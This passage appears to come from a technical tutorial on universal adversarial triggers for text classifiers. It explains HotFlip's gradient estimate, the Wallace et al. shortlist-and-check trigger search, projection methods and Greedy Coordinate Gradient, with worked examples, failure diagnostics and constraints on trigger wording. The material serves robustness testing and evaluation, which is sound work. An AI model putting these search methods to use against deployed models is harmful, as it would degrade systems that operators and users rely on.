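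Across the benchmark's experiments, excluding one outlier, particle swarm search needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for a success rate that was 1.2% higher on average. Yoo and colleagues recommend importance ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarms otherwise. A fair comparison therefore needs a stated query budget as well as a fixed search space. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) includes a budget in its four-part description of a new attack, allowing 200 queries per text during training and 2,000 during evaluation.

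A study can also vary only the goal function. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), which replies to the benchmark and argues that simple heuristics are enough, tested two scores for candidate texts. One was the usual drop in the probability of the correct label. The other was the gap in log probability between the correct label and the most probable wrong label, capped once the wrong label led by a set margin. The choice of score made no difference to the results.

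An experimenter can change the components separately, but their effects interact, so the best search method in one search space may be a poor choice in another. On the same Yelp reviews, ranking words by their gradients worked as well as ranking them by substituting an "unknown" token when the replacements came from embedding neighbours (33.2% each). When the replacements came from HowNet, the gradient ranking did almost 15 points worse.

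All of these experiments swapped words in one text at a time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for triggers. A trigger has only a few positions, but each can be any token in the vocabulary, and the search has to score every candidate on a sample of texts.

### A list that mixes format with access

Simpler lists of attacks are popular because they are short. Lilian Weng's blog post *Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2023) sorts attacks on language models into five types. "Token manipulation" alters a small fraction of the tokens so that the model fails while the text keeps its meaning, and "gradient based attack" relies on gradient signals. The others are jailbreak prompting, in which people write prompts to get round a model's safety training, and human and model red-teaming, in which people or other models look for failures. Weng labels gradient-based attacks "white-box" and the other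 four types, including token manipulation, "black-box".

"Zoning tapping fiennes" fits two of these types. It adds three tokens to a review and leaves the reviewer's words alone, so it is token manipulation on a long review, where three tokens are a small fraction of the text, but not on a ten-word one. Wallace and colleagues found it with gradients, so it is also a gradient-based attack, which is how Weng classifies it. The two types overlap because they describe different components that every attack has. "Token manipulation" describes what the attacker changes, which is a matter of format, and "gradient-based" describes how the attacker finds the change, which is a matter of access.

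The same problem affects attacks other than triggers. Weng's section on gradients includes an attack that only replaces tokens and has a penalty for drifting from the original meaning, which is very close to her definition of token manipulation. She also recommends TextAttack as a collection of token manipulation methods, yet the library contains HotFlip, which she lists as gradient-based.

The triggers that Wallace and colleagues found on one reading-comprehension model also worked on another whose gradients they never used. The label "white-box" could therefore mislead someone who runs a closed model into assuming that gradient-found strings don't threaten it and testing only synonym swaps.

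Even so, the list is a good place to start. A tester who has only a web interface can see that methods requiring the target's gradients can't be used, and someone new to the subject learns which names to look up. The list also includes handwritten prompts, which the four components describe badly because a person has no fixed set of edits and no repeatable search procedure. It works less well as a form to fill in, which would need separate fields for format and access.

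### What universal attacks add

The four components were designed for attacks on one text at a time, and a universal attack needs three more fields.

The first field is the set of inputs the attacker optimises over. In TextAttack, a goal function checks whether one edited text succeeds relative to one original. The goal function for a trigger has to cover many texts, so a description should give the number of texts, their source and how the attacker selected them. This set can't be listed as a constraint, because a constraint also applies to one edited text at a time.

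The description also needs a separate field for access. The library marks an attack as black-box or not, which is enough when the attacker runs a new search for every text. For a universal attack, the field needs one entry for the access required to build the trigger and another for the access required to use it, as in an access statement.

The last component is the place of insertion. TextAttack can partly express this with constraints that protect part of the input, such as the first sentence of an inference pair or all words after a certain position. But in a word-swap attack the search finds the place, whereas in a trigger attack the attacker normally fixes it in advance. The trigger "nobody" was placed before the second sentence of each pair, and there is no reason to assume it would do the same damage before the first.

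The word "transformation" also becomes ambiguous. The attack inserts three words in front of a review, but the search finds those words by replacing the tokens in the three positions. Describing the transformation only as "token replacement" might suggest that the attack overwrites parts of the review.

### Similarity when nothing is replaced

Constraints on meaning normally compare the edited text with the original. If an attacker replaces "perfect" with "spotless", for example, they can check that the two words are close in meaning and belong to the same part of speech. The attacker can't apply these checks when adding "zoning" to the front of a review, because there is no original word to compare it with.

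Checks on the whole text can still be computed, but they reveal much less about the trigger. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that separate two texts. Counted in words, it is three for both "zoning tapping fiennes" and "bad bad bad", although only the second expresses an opinion about the film. The percentage of added words depends mostly on the review's length, so three words amount to 30% of a ten-word review but 1.5% of a 200-word one. A sentence-similarity score may have the same weakness, because the unchanged part of a long text can outweigh a short addition that changes the model's answer.

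Adding text is less disruptive than replacing it in one respect, because the reviewer's sentences are all still there and a person can read past the odd words at the front. An evaluator has to check whether the added words change the correct answer and whether they look out of place. Some word-swap attacks protect the opinion in the text by not letting the search replace sentiment words, whereas Wallace and colleagues did not let their search add them.

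### Rules in place of strings

An attacker can also apply one editing rule to every text, so that each text changes differently. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for find-and-replace rules that keep a text's meaning but change the model's answer. One of their rules replaces "color" with "colour". A model answered "pink" when asked what color a tray in a picture was, but "green" when the question used the British spelling.

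Their method starts from individual texts. It paraphrases each one by machine-translating it into Portuguese and French and back again, and keeps the paraphrases that make a correct answer wrong. To measure whether a paraphrase $x'$ keeps the meaning of the original $x$, it uses

$$S(x,x')=\min\left(1,\frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right)$$

where $P(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that the round trip produces the paraphrase and $P(x\mid x)$ the probability that it gives back the original sentence. Dividing by the second makes scores comparable between sentences with many good paraphrases and sentences with few.

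The method then generalises each successful change into candidate rules. If "Which color is it?" fools the model where "What color is it?" did not, the candidates are to replace "What" with "Which", "What color" with "Which color", and "What" before any noun with "Which". The method drops rules that preserve meaning in fewer than 90% of cases, such as replacing "What" with "Which" regardless of context, which produces questions like "Which is he doing?" A greedy algorithm then picks a small set of the remaining rules that changes many answers without covering the same examples twice, and a person decides which rules reveal real bugs. People only helped to set the similarity threshold and vetted the results, although Weng describes the rules as manually proposed.

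The effects are small compared with those of a trigger. Changing "is" to "was" flipped 4% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions, and four rules together flipped more than 10% of the picture-question model's. Ribeiro and colleagues call their rules universal, but none comes near causing errors on most inputs. The denominators include texts that a rule doesn't change, so the rate on the texts it does change must be higher.

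Experts didn't always agree with the automatic constraint. On average, they accepted 17.32 of 20 sentiment rules as preserving meaning, but only 8.69 of 20 for questions about pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained the models. On examples built to trigger these bugs, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for picture questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

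The same paper reports that HotFlip's word swaps produced adversarial examples for only about 1.6% of texts in sentiment analysis, against about 33% for its own paraphrases. The two attacks differ in both transformation and constraints, since HotFlip changes single words under strict similarity limits, while the paraphrases can reword a phrase. The 33% also comes from a version in which people picked the best of five paraphrases, and the fully automatic version reached 26%. The paraphrases may well be better at finding bugs, but these figures can't show which component accounts for the difference.

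The table below describes five attacks using all seven fields. It omits thresholds and budgets, which a real description would need. The HotFlip column follows the word-swap version in TextAttack, and the embedding column follows Gao and Oates. A fluent trigger, one that reads like ordinary language, differs from other triggers found with gradients only in its constraint and in the score that enforces it.

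| Field | HotFlip | Gradient-found trigger | Fluent trigger | Rewriting rule | Embedding perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Wrong label on one text | Wrong answer on most texts, often a chosen one | Wrong answer on most texts, often a chosen one | Wrong answers on many texts the model had right | Wrong label on most texts |
| Transformation | Replace words in the text | Insert one string; the search replaces tokens within it | Insert one string; the search replaces tokens within it | Find a pattern and replace it | Add one vector to token embeddings |
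| Constraints | Similar embedding, same part of speech, limit on words changed | Fixed length; sometimes a list of banned words | Fixed length; high probability under a language model | At least 90% of rewrites keep the meaning | Limit on the size of the vector |
| Search method | Beam search guided by gradients | Shortlist from gradients, then runs of the model | Shortlist from gradients, then runs of the model, with fluency in the score | Generalise from successful paraphrases, then select greedily | Adjust the vector's numbers directly |
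| Inputs optimised over | One text | A sample of texts | A sample of texts | A set of correctly answered examples | A sample of texts |
| Access | Weights, for each new text | Weights to build; text submission to use | Weights to build; text submission to use | Predictions to build; text submission to use | Weights to build; access inside the model to use |
| Place of insertion | None; the search picks which words to replace | Fixed in advance, usually the start or end | Fixed in advance, usually the start or end | None; the rule edits the first match in each text | Every token's embedding |

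## Choosing replacement tokens from gradients

To build a trigger, an attacker starts with placeholder words and replaces them until the model errs often enough. Choosing the replacements is the hard part. If the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, each position in the trigger has 29,999 alternatives, and testing them all means running the model on a batch of reviews 29,999 times. With white-box access, the attacker can use the gradient to predict which few tokens are worth testing.

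### Why a gradient step misses the vocabulary

The most direct method treats an embedding like the pixels of an image. The attacker shifts the embedding slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then looks for a token with the new embedding, but there is almost never one. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a film-review classifier with a dictionary of 10,000 words, each represented by 128 numbers. Even if we count only the sign of each number, 128 numbers allow about $3.4\times10^{38}$ patterns, so 10,000 words can match only a tiny fraction of them.

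The attacker can move to the nearest real embedding instead, but after a short step this is usually the one they started from. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, rejected random sampling around an embedding because the token nearest to the sampled point would often be the old one. A long step reaches other tokens, but the gradient describes the slope of the loss at the starting point, and the slope may be quite different where the step ends.

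Letting the vectors move freely for thousands of steps and converting them to tokens only at the end doesn't help much either. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that vectors trained this way perform much worse after conversion to the nearest tokens.

Papernot and colleagues solved this by considering only real words from the start. Their algorithm selects a word in the review, then searches the dictionary for a replacement. It chooses the word for which the signs of the difference between the two words' vectors best match the signs of the gradient. Replacing about 9 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71 words, made the classifier mislabel all of the roughly 2,000 reviews it was trained on. But matching signs is a crude method, because a coordinate that barely affects the loss counts as much as one that affects it strongly.

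### HotFlip's estimate

HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al.) is also limited to real replacements. It uses both the size and the sign of the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would change the loss.

Suppose one position in a text holds the character $u$. The model can represent it by a one-hot vector $x$, which has one entry for each character in the alphabet, with a 1 in the entry for $u$ and 0 everywhere else. Replacing $u$ with $v$ subtracts 1 from the first character's entry and adds 1 to the second's. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss $J$ changes with each entry. If those rates stayed constant over the whole swap, the change in loss would be

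$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(v)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(u)}}$$

where $x^{(v)}$ and $x^{(u)}$ are the entries for the new and old characters. If the gradient is 0.7 in the new character's entry and 0.2 in the old one's, the swap should raise the loss by about 0.5. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it uses the slope of the loss at the current text and ignores any curvature.

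The model can obtain an embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by its embedding table. This multiplication also works when the vector's entries are fractions, so the gradient with respect to that vector exists, even though no real text has half of one character and half of another in the same position.

One forward pass and one backward pass produce the gradient entries for every character at every position, so Ebrahimi and colleagues can use them to score every possible single replacement, which they call a flip. Their attack is untargeted, so they choose the flip with the largest predicted increase in the loss against the correct label.

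HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of flips. Inserting a letter into a word pushes the later letters one place to the right, which changes the character at each of those places. The estimate adds up all these changes, then divides by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of flips, so that an edit doesn't score highly just because it involves many flips. In experiments on news articles, about 80% of the attack's edits were plain flips.

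For word-level models, it is easier to write the same estimate with embeddings. The gradient entry for a token equals the dot product of that token's embedding with the gradient at the embedding currently in place. (A dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.) The estimate becomes

$$\Delta J \approx (e_v-e_u)\cdot\nabla_{e_u}J$$

where $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and $\nabla_{e_u}J$ is the gradient of the loss at the old one. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, derive this version for attacks on translation models. Scoring every word in the vocabulary at every position takes a single matrix multiplication, which they say costs no more than the model's own final step of scoring possible output words.

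The formula also shows why the estimate can mislead. At any one position, the old token contributes the same amount to every candidate's score, so the ranking depends only on $e_v\cdot\nabla_{e_u}J$. Doubling the length of a candidate's embedding doubles this product, so tokens with long embeddings tend to get extreme scores. These are often the tokens furthest from the current one, where the gradient at the current token is least reliable for estimating the change in $J$.

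### What the estimate saves

One flip is often not enough to change a label, and Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search to find several that work together. Each step extends the texts kept so far by another flip, using a new gradient for each of them, because the slopes at the original text may no longer apply. The score of a series of $n$ flips is the sum of their estimated effects:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\partial J(x_{t-1})}{\partial c_t}$$

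where $c_t$ is the flip made at step $t$ and $x_{t-1}$ is the text as it stood just before that flip.

This search takes $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes, where $b$ is the beam width (the number of texts kept at each step) and $r$ is the maximum number of flips. Computing the exact loss of every possible flip would take $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes, because each text in the beam has $L$ character positions and each position can hold any of the $|V|$ characters in the alphabet.

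For a 200-character news item and an alphabet of 70 characters, a beam width of 10 and a limit of 20 flips give about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Exact checking would take about 2.8 million forward passes. (The lengths are invented, but the beam width and the limit of 10% of the characters match the paper's experiments.)

With beam search, which keeps several texts at each step, HotFlip made the news classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles tested. Greedy search, which keeps only the best text, did worse, especially when the classifier had to be highly confident in the wrong label.

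### The trigger search

Wallace and colleagues adapted HotFlip's estimate to triggers. They average it over many texts and use it only to shortlist replacement tokens, then choose from the shortlist by computing the exact loss.

1. Choose the trigger's length and fill it with placeholders, such as "the the the" for a word-level model or a row of the letter "a" for a character-level one.
2. Add this trigger to every text in a batch and compute the loss against the target label.
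3. Run the backward pass and average the gradients over the batch, which gives one vector for each position in the trigger.
4. Score every token in the vocabulary at every position with the first-order estimate.
5. Shortlist the $k$ best-scoring tokens for each position.
6. Go through the positions from left to right. At each one, try the shortlisted tokens, run the model on the batch, and keep the triggers with the lowest exact loss. The beam width determines how many to keep.
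7. Repeat from step 2 with the best trigger until the loss stops falling.

For position $i$ of the trigger, step 4 looks for the token that achieves

$$\arg\min_{e'\in\mathcal V}\;(e'-e_i)\cdot\bar g_i$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the token now in that position, $e'$ is a candidate's embedding, $\mathcal V$ is the set of all token embeddings and $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient. The formula has a minimum where HotFlip has a maximum because this attack is targeted: the attacker wants to lower the loss against the wrong label.

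Averaging the gradients adds no further error to the estimate. Because a dot product is linear, scoring a token against the average gradient gives the same number as scoring it against each text's gradient and then averaging the scores. Once the attacker has the average, scoring the vocabulary takes the same amount of computation for a thousand reviews as for one. For natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues also averaged the gradients of two models to find words that would work on both.

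The shortlist makes exact checking practical. For the three-word sentiment trigger, Wallace and colleagues shortlisted 20 tokens per position and kept one trigger at a time, so they tested 60 candidates on the batch in each round. Testing a full vocabulary of 30,000 tokens at all three positions would require 90,000 tests. For reading comprehension, they kept five triggers, which raises the number of tests to as many as 100 per position.

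Unlike HotFlip, the search takes a shortcut by computing the gradients only once per round, from the trigger at the start of the round. By the time it reaches the third position, it may have replaced the first two tokens, so the shortlist for the third is slightly out of date. Checking the exact loss keeps the search from accepting a bad token on the shortlist, but it can't recover a good token that is missing from it.

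Wallace and colleagues tested how much some settings matter. With a five-word trigger on a sentiment classifier, a longer shortlist improved the results greatly. A wider beam made little or no difference for classification but helped considerably in reading comprehension. A likely reason is that reading-comprehension triggers depend on how their words fit together, since shuffling the words around the target answer usually made those triggers less successful. The placeholders mattered little, as starting from the token closest to the average of all embeddings gave similar results to starting from "the".

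The method assumes that each token has one fixed embedding. ELMo computes a word's embedding from the sentence around it, so it has no table of word embeddings to search. Wallace and colleagues instead attacked ELMo at the character level, where embeddings don't depend on context, and limited the search to 94 letters, digits and punctuation marks.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues carried the same shortlist-and-check idea to large language models, in a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

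### A worked example

A small invented example shows why the search needs both the average and the exact check. Suppose a trigger has one token, each embedding has only two coordinates, and the batch contains two inputs. A low loss means that the model gives the target label. The loss on input $i$ is

$$L_i(e)=\tfrac12\lVert e-c_i\rVert^2$$

where $e$ is the trigger token's embedding and $\lVert e-c_i\rVert$ is its distance from a point $c_i$ at which the attack on that input would work perfectly. For input 1 this point is $c_1=(2,0)$, and for input 2 it is $c_2=(0,2)$. The current token's embedding is $(0,0)$, at distance 2 from both points, so the loss is 2 on each input and the mean loss is 2.

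The gradient of this loss is $e-c_i$, which is $(-2,0)$ for input 1 and $(0,-2)$ for input 2. The average gradient is $(-1,-1)$. The vocabulary contains three other tokens. For token B, at $(3,3)$, the estimated change in the average loss is $3\times(-1)+3\times(-1)=-6$.

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in mean loss | Exact loss on input 1 | Exact loss on input 2 | Exact mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
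| Current | (0, 0) | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | (1, 1) | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (3, 3) | −6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | (2, 0) | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

B has by far the best estimate but by far the worst loss, because it lies so far in the right direction that it overshoots both targets. An attacker who trusted the estimate would choose B and raise the mean loss from 2 to 5. An attacker who shortlisted only one token would test B, reject it and keep the current token, without ever testing A.

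For this loss, the exact change equals the estimate plus half the squared distance between the old and new embeddings. The estimate's error is therefore 1 for A, 9 for B and 2 for C. B is three times as far from the current token as A, so its error is nine times as large. Real models have much more complicated losses, but the estimate is still most reliable close to the current token.

C has the same estimate as A. It brings the loss on input 1 down to 0 but doubles the loss on input 2, so the mean stays at 2. C would be the best choice for an input-specific attack on input 1, but A is the best universal choice because it halves the loss on both inputs. With a shortlist of three, the search checks all the candidates and chooses A.

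### Moving first and looking for a word afterwards

The other main way of finding triggers keeps the gradient step and then moves to a nearby word, a process called projection. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, used it in 2019, the year in which Wallace and colleagues published their search. They start with random words and add them to a text. For each added word, they compute the gradient and move to

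$$z_i=e_i+\alpha\,\nabla_{e_i}L$$

where $e_i$ is the word's embedding, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The step size is positive for an untargeted attack and negative for a targeted one. They then replace the word with the vocabulary word closest to $z_i$ and go on to the next text.

"Closest" here means having the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the embeddings and ignores their lengths. The printed formula selects the word with the minimum "cos". Taken literally, this would be the least similar word, so "cos" must stand for a distance there.

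The paper is best known for showing that a single word, "abandonware", placed in front of every input cut a news classifier's accuracy from 93% to 50%. The classifier sorted articles into the same four categories that Ebrahimi and colleagues used. Five words chosen at random lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so the search clearly contributed to the larger drop.

The 50% figure comes from the most vulnerable of three models, which reads a text from left to right and classifies it from its final internal state. The second model averages its internal states over the whole text, and one word lowered its accuracy only from 92.8% to 87.9%. The third reads in both directions, and one word lowered its accuracy from 93.2% to 89.1%. With three words, the accuracy of all three models dropped to between 25% and 29%, about the level of a classifier that gives every article the same label.

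The result of projection depends heavily on the step size, as the four tokens of the worked example show. Suppose the attacker moves against the mean gradient and takes the nearest token by ordinary distance. A step of 0.4 times the gradient leads to $(0.4,0.4)$, which is still closer to the current token than to A, so the attacker returns to $(0,0)$, computes the same gradient and never leaves. A step of 1 lands exactly on A. A step of 3 lands on B, and the next step leads back to the starting token, so the attacker alternates between the two. If the attacker uses cosine similarity instead, they can't distinguish A from B, because both lie in the same direction.

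Wen and colleagues describe the first of these failures in practice. If the nearest tokens are far away and the step size is badly tuned, the embeddings "may become stagnant". To fix this, they keep a continuous copy of each embedding. They compute the gradient at the nearest real token but apply the step to the copy, so small steps add up. In the example, the copy moves to $(0.4,0.4)$ and then to $(0.8,0.8)$, where the nearest token is A. The mean gradient at A is zero, so the attack stops in the right place.

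Wallace and colleagues also tried projection, using Euclidean distance, but found that the linear estimate converged faster and used it in all their experiments. They give no figures for the difference, and their version of projection wasn't identical to Behjati and colleagues' method. The two methods also do different amounts of work per step. Projection needs one forward and one backward pass, while shortlist-and-check also has to run the model on every candidate.

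Arockiaraj and colleagues tested attacks on film reviews using three-word triggers. Their nearest-neighbour attack takes a small step along the averaged gradient and moves to the nearest embedding. Their random attack ignores the gradient and selects among random words by the loss each produces. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each attack.

| Attack | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
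|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Nearest neighbour after a gradient step | 68.0% | 39.0% |
| Random words, selected by loss | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Wallace and colleagues' search | 8.6% | 9.3% |

The gradient step without a loss check did worst in both directions, worse even than the random attack, which used no gradients. The gradient adds less than three points on positive reviews, where checking the loss seems to account for most of the success, and eleven points on negative reviews. These attacks could use sentiment words such as "lifeless", so good triggers are easy to find at random and some of the changed labels may not be errors. The gradient may matter more when such words are banned.

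Projection can do better on other tasks. Williams and colleagues compared several methods for recovering the text prompt behind an AI-generated image. Greedy Coordinate Gradient found a prompt close to its best within about 25 of 3,000 steps and then hardly improved. Wen and colleagues' projection method improved more slowly, but its final prompts produced images closer to the originals. However, all the methods were optimising a different measure, the match between prompt and image as scored by a separate model, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient finished slightly ahead on that measure. Faster convergence therefore does not show that a method ends up with better results, and which results are better also depends on the measure used.

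### When the estimate is poor

A search can stall because the first-order estimate selects the wrong tokens. A tester can check for this by comparing the predicted and exact change in loss for every shortlisted token, since the search already computes both. If most of the tokens predicted to lower the loss raise it instead, as B did, the estimate isn't helping.

The estimate can be poor but still useful. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found this on a harmless task, searching for short texts that strongly activate one internal feature of the language model Gemma 2 2B to learn what the feature represents. Among the tokens that Greedy Coordinate Gradient shortlisted, those with better estimates were hardly more likely to bring an improvement, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top of the list. The estimate also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly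 punctuation and formatting.

One remedy is to consider only tokens near the current one. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that language models handle badly, attributes the inaccuracy of earlier methods to candidates too far from the starting point and searches only a local region. Michel and colleagues tried a similar limit, allowing only the ten nearest neighbours of each word, partly to keep the estimate valid and partly to preserve meaning. Even when the estimate is accurate, such a limit can weaken the attack by excluding the most damaging words. On Czech–English translation with one of their models, unrestricted swaps lowered the quality score by about 25%, while swaps between neighbours lowered it by 15%.

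For triggers, a longer shortlist is usually the better remedy, because the new token doesn't have to preserve the old one's meaning. It requires more runs of the model, but it lets the search recover from a bad ranking. Adding random tokens to the shortlist is a useful control. If they lower the loss as often as the gradient's choices do, the attacker can skip the backward pass. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, random search performed about as well as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and they wondered why the gradient made so little difference.

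### When the trigger fits only the batch

An accurate estimate can still lead to a bad trigger if the batch is too small or too uniform. In the worked example, C has an exact loss of 0 on input 1, but its mean loss over both inputs is 2, no better than the placeholder's. If the batch contained only input 1, checking the exact loss would not reveal this, because the search computes that loss on the same batch.

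This overfitting shows up when the loss on the search batch keeps falling while the loss on a second set of texts, which the search never uses, levels off or rises. Larger batches reduce the problem, and so does drawing a new batch for each round, because a token that suits only a few texts will probably do badly on the next ones. Behjati and colleagues' algorithm updates the trigger after each text, so one unusual text can cause it to replace words that suit the rest. They note that small changes would let the method use batches.

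A longer shortlist makes overfitting somewhat more likely, because trying more tokens on one batch raises the chance that one of them does well there by luck.

### When no single swap helps

The search may also reach a local minimum, a trigger that no single replacement improves even though a better trigger exists. Suppose a two-word trigger has a loss of 2.0. Replacing the first word raises the loss to 2.3 and replacing the second raises it to 2.4, but replacing both lowers it to 0.5. A search that keeps only the best trigger at each position stays at 2.0. With a beam width of two, it can keep the 2.3 trigger alongside the original and find the better pair when it reaches the second word. This works only if the second word's replacement is on the shortlist and no other candidate takes the 2.3 trigger's place in the beam.

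A search can stall because it has reached a local minimum or because a poor estimate left useful tokens off the shortlist. In both cases, no shortlisted token lowers the loss. To tell which has happened, a tester can compute the exact loss for every token in the vocabulary at each position of the stalled trigger. This takes a lot of compute but needs doing only once. If any token lowers the loss, the shortlist was the problem; otherwise, the trigger is a local minimum for single replacements, at least on that batch.

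Restarting the search from different placeholders is a test that takes less compute. If some runs end with a much lower loss than others, the worse runs got stuck. Wallace and colleagues found that random restarts ended at similar losses, and concluded that many effective triggers exist. Cardoso and colleagues found, by contrast, that even runs from the same starting text diverged, with a median gap equal to 20% of the strongest activation that ordinary text produced. Starting from text written by the model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

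The difference probably comes from the tasks. Many words can push a sentiment classifier towards "negative", whereas some internal features respond almost exclusively to one token. If a search with restarts fails on the second kind of task, that is only weak evidence that no trigger exists.

### When the tokens change on the way to the model

The last failure happens outside the search, when the target's tokenizer splits the submitted trigger into tokens that differ from those found by the search, as in the earlier example of "zon" and "ing". You can recognize it when the loss is low during the search but much higher once someone enters the trigger as text.

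Ordinary text can also turn into a different token sequence when it is decoded and encoded again. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) measures how often this happens to language models' solutions to school mathematics problems. For one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, it happened to 4.1% of 2,048 solutions, or 5.2% when the prompt used a chat template. The paper treats this model as an exception. The rate for triggers could be lower because they are much shorter, or higher because a search produces token combinations that are rare in normal writing.

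Many language models reserve control tokens for purposes such as marking where a message begins. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes how such a token, when it leaks into text that a server later encodes again, becomes a string of ordinary tokens that spell its name. A search over the full vocabulary should exclude control tokens, because otherwise it may find a trigger that nobody can enter as text.

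Wallace and colleagues decoded the trigger after each replacement and split it into tokens again before continuing. With triggers of three to six word pieces, they found that this rarely affected the search. Michel and colleagues did the same with whole sentences in their attacks on translation models. It is safest to do this before the exact check, so that the attacker compares losses on the token sequences the model will actually receive. If the number of tokens changes, the positions no longer line up with the gradients, and the attacker has to compute new gradients before the next replacement.

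## Limiting the length, wording and meaning of the added text

A trigger search accepts any tokens that lower the loss, so the tester has to decide beforehand which strings count as a valid attack. Without limits on length and wording, the trigger could be long enough to outweigh the review it is added to, or could state the opposite opinion. These limits usually weaken the attack, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which ones were applied.

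### Length

Wallace and colleagues found that adding one word to positive film reviews cut accuracy from 86.2% to 46%. Adding ten words cut it to 13%, so one word caused more than half the drop that ten did. Wallace and colleagues describe length as a trade-off, because longer triggers work better but are easier to notice.

A longer trigger is sometimes less effective. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) ran the same search on another film-review classifier. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 18.9% with three words and 10.7% with five, but only to 15.5% with eight. There are far more eight-word strings to choose from, so the search probably missed a better one. A tester allowed eight words should try shorter triggers too.

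The unit of length also matters. When Wallace and colleagues attacked a classifier that builds words from characters, their trigger was one "word" of two letters and two symbols, which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. A one-word limit would allow any string without spaces, however long, so tests of such classifiers need a limit in characters.

A trigger's effect may also depend on the length of the text it is added to. In *Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) used two sets of film reviews, averaging 17 and 234 words per review. A nine-word trigger flipped 74.0% of negative texts in the first set, and a different nine-word trigger flipped 51.3% in the second. The classifiers had different training data, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

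### Banning opinion words

Wallace and colleagues used a published list to enforce their ban on sentiment words. They explain that without the ban, the search would return words such as "amazing" for negative reviews. A model may be right to change a review's label after such a word is added.

Arockiaraj and colleagues used the same search but describe no such ban. Their attack reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 8.6%, compared with 29.1% under the ban. The starting accuracies differed by about five points, so the ban may not account for the whole gap.

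Excluding a list of sentiment words doesn't settle every case. Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that would make a model classify negative reviews as positive, and found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. "Comedy" expresses no opinion, but Arockiaraj and colleagues found it among the most frequent words in positive reviews. The model had probably learned that association, which is the kind of weakness a tester wants to find. Song and colleagues also excluded a list of sentiment words, yet the gradient search they ran for comparison returned "vividly riveting soar", in which "riveting" is praise. Somebody should therefore check each trigger for such words before counting its successes.

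### When the added word changes the right answer

In natural language inference, almost any word can change what a sentence asserts, so banning a few words doesn't solve the problem. The trigger "nobody" worked on a dataset built from photo captions and introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Workers read a caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

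One caption reads "A soccer game with multiple males playing", and the second sentence, called the hypothesis, is "Some men are playing a sport". All five annotators chose entailment. The trigger changes the hypothesis to "Nobody some men are playing a sport", which isn't grammatical, so the right label depends on how the reader interprets it. If the reader ignores "nobody" as a stray word, the label is still entailment, and a model that answers "contradiction" is wrong. That answer is right if the reader takes the sentence to mean that nobody is playing a sport. Another reader might say that the sentence has no meaning and refuse to label it.

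"Championship" has a milder form of the same problem. If a reader takes the hypothesis to be about a championship match, the correct label is neutral, because the caption doesn't mention one. In one of the models that Wallace and colleagues tested, "championship" moved 98.40% of entailment pairs to neutral, and "sad" moved 94.19%. The caption doesn't reveal whether the men are sad either.

To settle this, a tester can give the altered pairs to people who haven't seen the originals and don't know which word is the trigger. The tester can use Bowman and colleagues' rule here too, collecting five labels for each pair and accepting a label that at least three people chose. The tester should add a "makes no sense" option and mix in unaltered pairs, because people disagree about those as well. In the original dataset, individual annotators matched the accepted label 89.0% of the time, and about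 2% of pairs had no majority. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) makes the same kind of comparison for edited texts. If people label the altered texts less accurately than the originals, a significant portion of the altered texts is invalid.

Wallace and colleagues report no such labels for "nobody", so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the model calls 99 of 100 altered entailment pairs contradictions, while most readers still see entailment in 40 of the pairs, most see contradiction in 45, and there is no majority on 15. The success rate over all pairs is then at most 40%, not 99%, because the tester can show errors only on the 40 pairs that readers still label entailment. But the model was wrong on at least 39 of those 40, so the weakness is severe. The tester should report both figures. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) makes a similar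 correction for edited sentences. Its "real" attack success rate counts only the successes that a reader would accept as having the original meaning.

### Searching for triggers that keep the label

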